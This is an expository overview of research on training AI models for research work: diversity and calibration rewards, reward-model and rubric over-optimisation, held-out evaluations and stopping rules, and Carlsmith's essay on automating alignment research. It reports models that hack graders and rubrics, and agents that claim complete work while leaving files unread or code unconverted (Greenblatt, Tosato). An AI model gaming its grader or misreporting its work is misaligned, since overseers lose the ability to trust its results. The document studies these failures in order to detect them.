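On a test of variety, ordinary GRPO reduced the number of distinct answers Llama 3.1 8B gave to each prompt from 5.28 to 2.08, while DARLING raised it slightly, to 5.49. DARLING also won 55.2% of its quality comparisons, compared with 48.7% for GRPO. In one example, the researchers asked a larger model four times where to shop for a leather wallet. The untrained model answered Amazon every time, and the trained one named three different brands.

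Results depend on how developers measure variety. When the DARLING team instead rewarded unusual word sequences on mathematics problems, the policy switched languages or added remarks about the problem's difficulty. Its single-attempt success rate fell slightly below that of ordinary GRPO, whereas DARLING raised the rate from 23.4% to 26.9%.

A reward for variety can also magnify a checker's mistakes. Suppose a model gives eight answers. Six are right in the same way, the seventh is wrong in an unusual way but the checker accepts it, and the checker rejects the eighth. Each right answer differs from two of the other seven, so it earns 2/7, or about 0.29. The accepted wrong answer differs from all seven and earns 1. Developers who reward variety should therefore audit the rare accepted answers first.

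### Asking for several answers at once

Developers can train the policy to list several possible answers in one output instead of rewarding differences between separate outputs. In *Reaching Beyond the Mode*, Puri, Damani and colleagues (2026) ask the policy for K different answers and reward it for the number that are correct. A separate rule requires the answers to differ.

They trained Qwen3-8B to give three possible diagnoses for each patient in a medical dataset. Its three answers were always different, and the share of correct diagnoses was 79%, compared with 62% for three independent answers from a model trained to give one. The accuracy of the first answer fell from 50% to 42%, possibly because the reward doesn't depend on the order of the answers. On short programming problems, even the first answer became more accurate, rising from 29% to 49%.

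The format suits research because an early list of explanations should include more than the most probable one. If the policy gave only one answer for the fish deaths, it would keep giving the heatwave. With three answers, it could also include the dam. But the reward can only count explanations that someone already knows to be correct.

### Research loops that keep repeating an idea

Variety can also disappear without any change to the model. *Beneath the Diff* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studied automated research loops in which a model edits an experiment's code, runs it, and keeps the edit if a score improves. The loops ran on four language-modelling tasks, mostly with Claude Opus 4.7.

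Over 500 rounds, the edits continued to change different lines of code, but the number of different kinds of edit fell by 50% to 70%. A developer who compared only the text of the edits would have missed this drop. On one task, the researchers sorted the edits into nine categories, such as changes to the learning rate, and measured their spread by entropy. The entropy fell from 1.76 to 1.18, equivalent to going from about six equally common categories to about three.

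By round 300, the loops' gains on the score that guided them were also 2.0 to 2.6 times as large as their gains on separate tests. He and colleagues ran another loop that picked edits at random from those the model had proposed in the first round. Its gains inside the loop were only about half as large as the ordinary loop's, but a much larger share carried over to the separate tests. Multiplying the relative size of the gains by the relative share that carried over shows that random edits achieved roughly 80% to 98% of the ordinary loop's improvement on those tests. Most of the model's apparent skill at choosing later edits therefore only raised the loop's own score.

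Raising the temperature, a setting that makes a model's word choices more random, had little effect on either problem. The researchers instead added three controls:

- favour kinds of edit that the loop has recently used less;
- reject an edit if its description closely resembles one of the last 200 accepted;
- run a separate test every ten rounds, and return to an earlier version if the loop's gains are no longer carrying over.

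With the two variety controls and the separate test combined, the number of kinds of edit fell by 21% instead of 68%. The share of the gains that carried over to a further test, which the system never used, rose from 41% to 74%, while the loop's own score improved almost as much as before. The share that carried over was 67% with the variety controls alone and 62% with the separate test alone. Variety therefore seems to help real progress in these loops, although the evidence comes from small models and short experiments.

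### Labelling speculative ideas

A policy that takes risks will often be wrong, so readers need to know which of its ideas are speculative. An ordinary correctness reward gives the policy no reason to tell them, because a wrong answer earns zero whether it sounds certain or doubtful. Puri and colleagues build on the same reward that Chandak and colleagues used for forecasts before they added their accuracy bonus, in which the policy also states a probability q that its answer is right:

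reward = y − (q − y)²

Here y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one.

As with forecasts, the policy does best by stating its real belief about any given idea, but it can still earn more by choosing safer ideas. With honest labels, a familiar idea with a 95% chance of being right earns 0.90 on average, while a speculative one with a 20% chance earns 0.04. To encourage speculation and honest labels together, a developer could reward novelty when an idea is right and give the penalty a smaller weight:

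reward = novelty × y − 0.25 × (q − y)²

If the correctness scores of ideas A, B and C are their real chances of being right, the expected rewards are:

| Idea | Chance of being right | Novelty | Honest label | Labelled 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 0.1 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| B | 50% | 0.6 | 0.24 | 0.20 |
| C | 20% | 1.0 | 0.16 | 0.04 |

Both speculative ideas now earn more than the safe one, and each earns the most with an honest label. Honest labeling remains the best choice for any positive weight on the penalty, but if the weight is very small, noise in the novelty score may obscure the incentive to label honestly.

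The labels can also apply to separate claims or alternatives. In a medical example from Puri and colleagues, the policy assigns 40% probability to tuberculosis and 30% each to pneumonia and bronchitis. An answer about the lake could likewise label it nearly certain that the oxygen ran out and much less certain that the dam was the cause.

All of this requires y to be trustworthy. If y comes from a faulty checker, the policy learns to predict whether the checker will accept an output, not whether the output is correct. In the earlier example, 10% of outputs were correct but the checker accepted 27%, so a policy whose labels were perfectly calibrated to that checker would state an average probability of 27%. If an audit reveals such a gap, readers should see the lower number.

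## Find out whether training improved the work or only its appearance

A rising reward shows only that the policy has learned to earn higher scores. Its work may have improved, or it may have learned to produce outputs that the grader overrates. Some overrating is unavoidable when people choose outputs by an imperfect score, so it helps to know how much to expect from chance alone.

### Why the highest score is too high

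Suppose a policy writes 100 answers to a question and a grader picks the one it scores highest. The answers' true quality has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The grader's score is the true quality plus an independent random error with the same average and standard deviation. On average, the winning score will be about 3.5, but the winner's true quality only about 1.8. The highest score tends to go to an answer that is good and that the grader also overrated. Quality and error vary equally here, so each accounts for half of the winning score on average.

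Statisticians call this regression to the mean. If quality and error both follow a normal distribution and the errors average zero,

expected quality = average quality + (score − average score) × V ÷ (V + E)

where V is the variance of the true quality and E is the variance of the error. If the error had a standard deviation of 2, its variance would be 4 and quality would supply only a fifth of the winning score. The winner would then score about 5.6 and have a true quality of about 1.1.

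Random errors of this kind weaken selection but don't reverse it, since choosing from more answers still gives a better winner. Exploitable errors are more harmful. Suppose one answer in 100 has a true quality of −2 but contains a trick that earns it a higher score than any answer without the trick.

| Answers to choose from | Winning score, random errors only | Winner's true quality | Winner's true quality if some answers use the trick |
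|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.0 |
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 0.8 |
| 100 | 3.5 | 1.8 | −0.6 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 | −2.0 |

A sample of ten answers usually contains no trick, so the grader picks a good answer. With a hundred answers, there is at least one trick 63% of the time, and the grader always picks a trick when there is one. Reinforcement learning is similar, because each update makes high-scoring answers more likely. If true quality falls while the reward rises, the policy is probably exploiting errors in the grader.

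### The first measurements

Measuring this with human raters would have taken too many ratings, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, treated one large reward model's scores as the truth. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers and trained smaller reward models on those labels. They then optimised against the smaller models, either with reinforcement learning or by picking the best of up to 60,000 answers. As optimisation continued, the answers' scores from the smaller models kept rising, while their scores from the large model rose and then fell.

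When they picked the best of many answers, the true score followed a simple curve:

true score = d × (α − β × d)

Here d measures how far the optimised policy has moved from the original. It is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two sets of probabilities. The constant α sets the early gain, and β sets how quickly errors overtake it. The peak comes at d = α ÷ (2β). Halving β would double both the distance to the peak and its height.

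Gao and colleagues point out that simple random error can't explain the fall. Larger reward models and more training data gave higher true scores. A penalty for moving away from the original policy worked no better than stopping training early, though this may depend on their settings. In Goel and colleagues' experiments, adding such a penalty reduced the share of requirements met by a small model's plans from 29.7% to 23.3%.

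*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found a similar curve for methods that learn from preferences without a separate reward model. Correcting for answer length during training did not prevent over-optimisation and may have made it worse.

Collecting more human comparisons helps, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive an upper limit on the true improvement:

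improvement ≤ σ × √(2 × min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

M is the number of comparisons, K is the divergence the developer allows (d²), p is the share of possible answers relevant to a given prompt, and σ is the standard deviation of true quality. In experiments with up to 300,000 comparisons, a curve of this shape explained 97–99% of the variation in results. When the number of comparisons limits improvement, doubling the improvement requires quadrupling the logarithm, which takes about a trillion comparisons instead of a thousand. Letting the policy move further than the comparisons can support doesn't raise the limit, but it gives the policy more opportunities to exploit errors.

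### Over-optimisation with rubrics

Rubrics have the same problem. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on medical and scientific questions, with GPT-4o-mini checking its answers against rubrics. Every 20 steps, both GPT-4o-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded the model's answers on a separate benchmark. Claude costs at least 20 times as much as GPT-4o-mini, which is too expensive for grading every training output.

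On the medical benchmark, the score Claude gave peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the score GPT-4o-mini gave climbed to 72%. On the scientific benchmark, Claude's score fell from a peak of 67.5% to about 46% by step 600. Yang and colleagues accept that Claude's grades are not ground truth, but a constant bias in either grader would only shift its curve up or down, and could not make one fall while the other rose. The answers also suggest that quality declined. Late in training, they consisted largely of repeated headings and placeholder lists, and every answer to a scientific question ran to the length limit.

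At every training step, the team leaves out a random 30–50% of each rubric's requirements, so that a trick aimed at one requirement doesn't always raise the score. All the answers in a group are scored with the same shortened rubric. Across three sizes of model, this raised Claude's average score late in training by up to 3 points on medicine and 7 on science, but it hardly changed the peak scores. Knowing when to stop mattered more than shortening the rubrics, since stopping the ordinary run at its peak on science would have given a score of 67.5%, compared with an average of 57.4% late in the best run with shortened rubrics.

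Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, separated the grader's mistakes from the rubric's. They measured the grader's mistakes as the share of its newly credited requirements for which all three models on a stronger panel rejected the credit. With GPT-4o-mini as the training grader, this share rose from 39% to 65% on medicine during training. With GPT-OSS-120B, a better grader, it stayed between 15% and 21%. Both graders made the same kinds of mistake, such as giving full credit for half of a two-part requirement or crediting a claim that the answer only implied.

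A better grader could not fix the rubric, though. The panel compared medical answers from the model trained with GPT-OSS-120B and the untrained model. It preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when it had the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when it didn't. On 7-point scales, the trained model's answers scored 1.07 points higher for completeness, but 0.85 lower for factual correctness and 2.91 lower for conciseness. About 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded answers for containing something, and less than 9% penalised errors or unwanted material. Listing every way an answer could go wrong is much harder than listing what a good one should mention.

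By contrast, the experts in Goel and colleagues' study preferred the rubric-trained model's plans, perhaps partly because of its word limit and stricter grading. Mahmoud and colleagues' comparison involved no people and only one training run per set-up. Even so, a developer who had tested this model only against its rubric would have reported a large improvement.

### A test that stays outside training

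The following procedure combines the precautions from these studies:

1. Before training, set aside a trusted evaluation. Its prompts and raters should have no part in the reward, the rubrics or the choice of settings.
2. At regular intervals, have the policy answer the same set-aside prompts. Score its answers with the training grader and with a stronger grader from another model family.
3. At some of these checkpoints, have experts compare the answers with the untrained model's, in random order and without knowing which is which. Ask which answer is better overall, and don't show them the rubric.
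4. Track length, tone and the number of false claims.
5. Decide in advance which results will end the training.
6. Test the chosen checkpoint once more on fresh prompts.

A grader from another model family is useful because models still favour their own outputs. Queen and Zou (2026), in *The shelf life of LLM findings*, retested 50 published findings on 20 models released between July 2024 and September 2026. Graders' preference for their own outputs had grown stronger, while their preference for longer answers had weakened but not disappeared. Because 44% of the findings had largely vanished, developers should measure a grader's current biases instead of relying on old papers. Even a grader from another family may not be independent, since leading graders share many blind spots. For the most capable models, no stronger grader exists, and Goel and colleagues note that human experts would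 have to do the grading.

Comparing trained and untrained answers side by side also protects the result from changes in the raters' standards, which would affect both answers.

The developer can test whether length explains the improvement by comparing win rates among pairs of answers of similar length. If the trained model wins 65% of all comparisons but only half of the similar-length ones, most of its advantage may come from writing more. The extra text may be useful, so someone also has to read it. To test the effect of tone, the developer can have a model rewrite the untrained model's answers in the trained model's style without changing any claims. If this raises the training grader's scores almost as much as training did, the trained model has mostly learned a style.

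The last step guards against regression to the mean, because the checkpoint that looks best out of many is ahead partly by luck, as is the best of many repeated runs.

### When to stop

Suppose a developer trains a model to explain environmental accidents like the fish deaths in the invented lake. Every hundred steps, experts make 200 blind comparisons between its explanations and the untrained model's. Training stops if the training grader's score is still rising while the other grader's has fallen at two checkpoints in a row. It also stops if the model's win rate in the expert comparisons drops below its best value by more than chance would explain.

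| Step | Training grader | Grader from another family | Blind win rate | Typical length (words) | False claims per answer | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 38 | – | 400 | 1.0 | start |
| 100 | 55 | 47 | 61% | 450 | 0.9 | continue |
| 200 | 64 | 50 | 64% | 520 | 0.9 | continue |
| 300 | 70 | 49 | 57% | 690 | 1.3 | continue, but read the answers |
| 400 | 75 | 46 | 48% | 880 | 1.9 | stop and return to step 200 |

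Step 400 would look best on the training grader's scores alone. The lower win rate at step 300 could be due to chance, but a 16-point drop with 200 comparisons at each checkpoint is unlikely to be. The growing length and extra false claims suggest why the win rate fell. At $15 a comparison, the 800 expert verdicts would cost $12,000, so a developer might use the second grader more often and call in experts only when the two graders' scores start to diverge.

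Mahmoud and colleagues propose an even cheaper warning sign. The policy writes answers with the rubric in view, and a program then calculates how probable the same policy would find those answers without the rubric:

gap = average log probability without the rubric − average log probability with it

The gap is usually negative, and it moves towards zero as the policy learns to meet the rubric without being prompted to. In four runs, the gap closely tracked the stronger panel's score (correlations of 0.91 to 0.97) and peaked within 100 steps of it, whereas the training grader's score peaked at or near the end of the run.

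However, Moya and colleagues' proof covers signals calculated from the policy's own probabilities, so this signal can't be reliable in every case. It also depends on the policy writing good answers when it sees the rubric. A change in the gap is therefore a good reason to run the trusted evaluation early, but it can't replace that evaluation.

Testing the grader in advance isn't enough either. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026) warns that models without special training are easy to exploit with reinforcement learning when they are used to grade mathematics.

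### Models that oversell unfinished work

A model that works on its own for hours can also give a misleading account of what it did. In Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (April 2026), the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt describes models that stop early, claim to have finished and play down problems. He says this happens mostly on large, difficult tasks that a program can't easily check.

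In one case, Greenblatt asked Claude Opus 4.5 to convert a program so that users could interrupt it while it ran. The model added new versions of most functions but left the program using the old ones. The existing tests passed because the code they covered hadn't changed. The model's report described this as an "additive approach". When Greenblatt asked directly whether it had made the conversion, it answered that it hadn't.

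A second copy of the model can review the work. Reviewers did reasonably well in simple cases and when told exactly what kind of cheating to look for, but in other cases misleading write-ups persuaded them. Their ratings were sometimes poorly correlated with real progress, partly because runs in which the model cheated achieved less but looked better. A developer who used such ratings as a reward would train the policy to cheat.

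Greenblatt suspects the problem arose because poor grading of hard-to-check tasks during training rewarded the appearance of success, but this is a guess. The observations come from one expert's experience, mainly with Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, on unusually hard tasks with little supervision. Greenblatt accepts that these conditions probably make the problem more common and more visible. In many of the examples, it is also unclear whether the model could have done better.

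Greenblatt gave about a 70% chance that the behaviour would be greatly reduced within a year, and about a 45% chance that it would be almost completely gone. These forecasts apply to tasks that are as hard for future models as current tasks are for today's models. Greenblatt thought similar problems would very likely persist on tasks that are extremely hard to check, where experts often disagree.

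The forecasts run until April 2027, and the evidence so far is mixed. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Tosato (2026) asked 12 leading models to review sets of files and compared each final report with the record of what the model had done. In 67.9% of runs, the model left some files unread. In 80.4% of those runs, it either claimed a complete review or didn't mention the unread files, so more than half of all runs ended in a misleading report. Models that falsely claimed a complete review missed planted defects about 1.8 times as often as models that read every file.

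This confirms Greenblatt's main observation across several companies' models, on a task where anyone could check the claim against the record. It doesn't show whether the behaviour has become rarer, because Tosato has no earlier measurements on the same task.

Research papers written by AI systems show a similar problem. EconoTimes' *Carnegie Mellon Researchers Find Integrity Problems in 114 AI Research Papers* (2026) reports that researchers found integrity defects in 114 of the 135 such papers they assessed. None of the 135 met all the criteria scientists had set.

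By contrast, *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) covers a report that found OpenAI's and Anthropic's newest models far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. Both findings could be true, because a model can stop breaking the rules of a task and still exaggerate how much of it is done. A training signal should therefore be based on the record of the work as well as the final report.

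### Work that no experiment or proof can settle

Some research leaves no record that could settle whether it is right. Nobody can run an experiment to decide whether an ethical theory is true, or whether a plan for controlling future AI systems overlooks some danger. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith considers such questions in an essay on automating alignment research, the study of how to make AI systems behave as people intend. The essay sorts research by how people can evaluate it:

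- In some work, a single number measures progress, such as how well a model predicts text.
- In ordinary science, people have to interpret results, but experiments and mathematics eventually settle most disputes.
- In conceptual research, people can only think about the question and argue.

Carlsmith argues that people have a good record of evaluating science but a much weaker one of evaluating conceptual research, as the lasting disagreements in philosophy and politics show. Developers should therefore first automate the alignment research that experiments or formal methods can test. Large numbers of automated researchers could then help find better ways of evaluating the rest.

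One way to find out is to help people judge outputs better. Automated researchers could test whether people reach better verdicts when a model breaks an argument into small steps, or when two models debate it. Another way is to study the process behind the output. Readers who can't check a physics textbook may still trust it because they know who wrote it and how. Similarly, experiments on a model's behaviour and internal workings might show whether a model that is careful on questions people can check is also careful on questions they can't.

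The argument's starting point is strong because it relies on research that people already know how to evaluate, and companies have commercial reasons to automate similar work in other sciences. The argument is weaker when it moves from questions with known answers to questions without them, because a debate that helps people with the first kind may still mislead them on the second. Carlsmith accepts that such experiments are harder to run in fields like philosophy, and that building good automated researchers might require conceptual advances. This part of the argument also excludes models that deliberately sabotage their work.

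### Two objections

Critics of the essay reply that ordinary science also needs conceptual judgement. Suppose one team measures how fast dead algae disappear from the bed of the invented lake, and assumes that they rotted there. Another team watches algae rot in a tank and finds that it takes ten times as long. Repeating the experiments confirms both results. The contradiction disappears only when somebody realises that a current was carrying algae out of the lake, so the first team wasn't measuring rotting. If a model trained on experimental results never learns to make such inferences, it won't be good at ordinary science either.

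Carlsmith answers that the category depends on how people can evaluate a claim, not on the kind of thinking that produced it. Once somebody suggests the current, a net at the outlet can test the idea, so this still counts as ordinary science. That answer works well for an insight a model has already proposed. The objection is stronger as a warning about training, because rewarding confirmed insights doesn't ensure that the policy will find the ones that matter.

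The other objection is that no one can verify a model's report that a study overlooks nothing important, because that is a claim about every consideration anybody might have raised. A scientist can check a specific criticism, such as that a study of the lake lacks a comparison with other lakes. A reward for valid criticisms would teach the policy to find faults that people recognise, but no reward can count a fault that everyone has missed.

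Carlsmith replies that the same difficulty arises in other fields. A company that asks a model for a more efficient design can measure how well the suggested design works, but never learns whether the model missed a better one. Companies therefore have good reason to work on the problem, and alignment research may be no harder in this respect.

The comparison is convincing when an omission means only a missed opportunity. A good design is still useful if a better one exists. But if a safety plan doesn't account for a fatal flaw, the plan fails, and so may everything that depends on it. The objection therefore applies most strongly to verdicts that a plan is safe or an argument is complete.

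Developers can measure part of the problem by planting flaws in sound arguments and counting how many the model finds. They could also use arguments in which people discovered a serious flaw only years later, provided the model hasn't read about the discovery. Both tests cover only flaws that somebody already knows about, but they could still show whether a model finds as many as human experts do, a more realistic standard than finding all of them.

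### Plausible but wrong answers

Some AI safety researchers think the greatest danger in conceptual work is a convincing but wrong answer. Training on quick feedback could improve a model's persuasiveness faster than its accuracy. People would test the model on questions with quick answers, find it excellent, and then trust it on questions whose answers take years to emerge. A software developer who is impressed by a new tool on simple examples may discover its limits within hours, but people could discover the flaws in a safety plan only after others have built on it.

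Sceptics reply that a model with this fault is not very capable. If it writes unsound safety plans, its proposals for improving AI systems should be unsound too, so it can't do much harm. This is a fair argument against assuming that a model that does careless research has a hidden ability to do brilliant research.

But the reply leaves out the difference in feedback between the two kinds of work. If a model proposes 100 ways to make an AI system faster and 90 fail, quick tests can filter out the failures. If it proposes 100 arguments that a system is safe, there may be no quick test, so people keep the arguments they find most convincing. How convincing an argument seems is an imperfect measure of its soundness, so the arguments they keep will probably be less sound than they appear.

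An honest "I don't know" is more useful than a convincing wrong answer, because people then know to keep looking. A training signal can encourage it by penalising confident errors more than admissions of ignorance, as the forecasting rewards do. For conceptual questions, though, developers can apply such a penalty only where someone has established the right answer, and they have to hope the model also learns to admit ignorance on the others.
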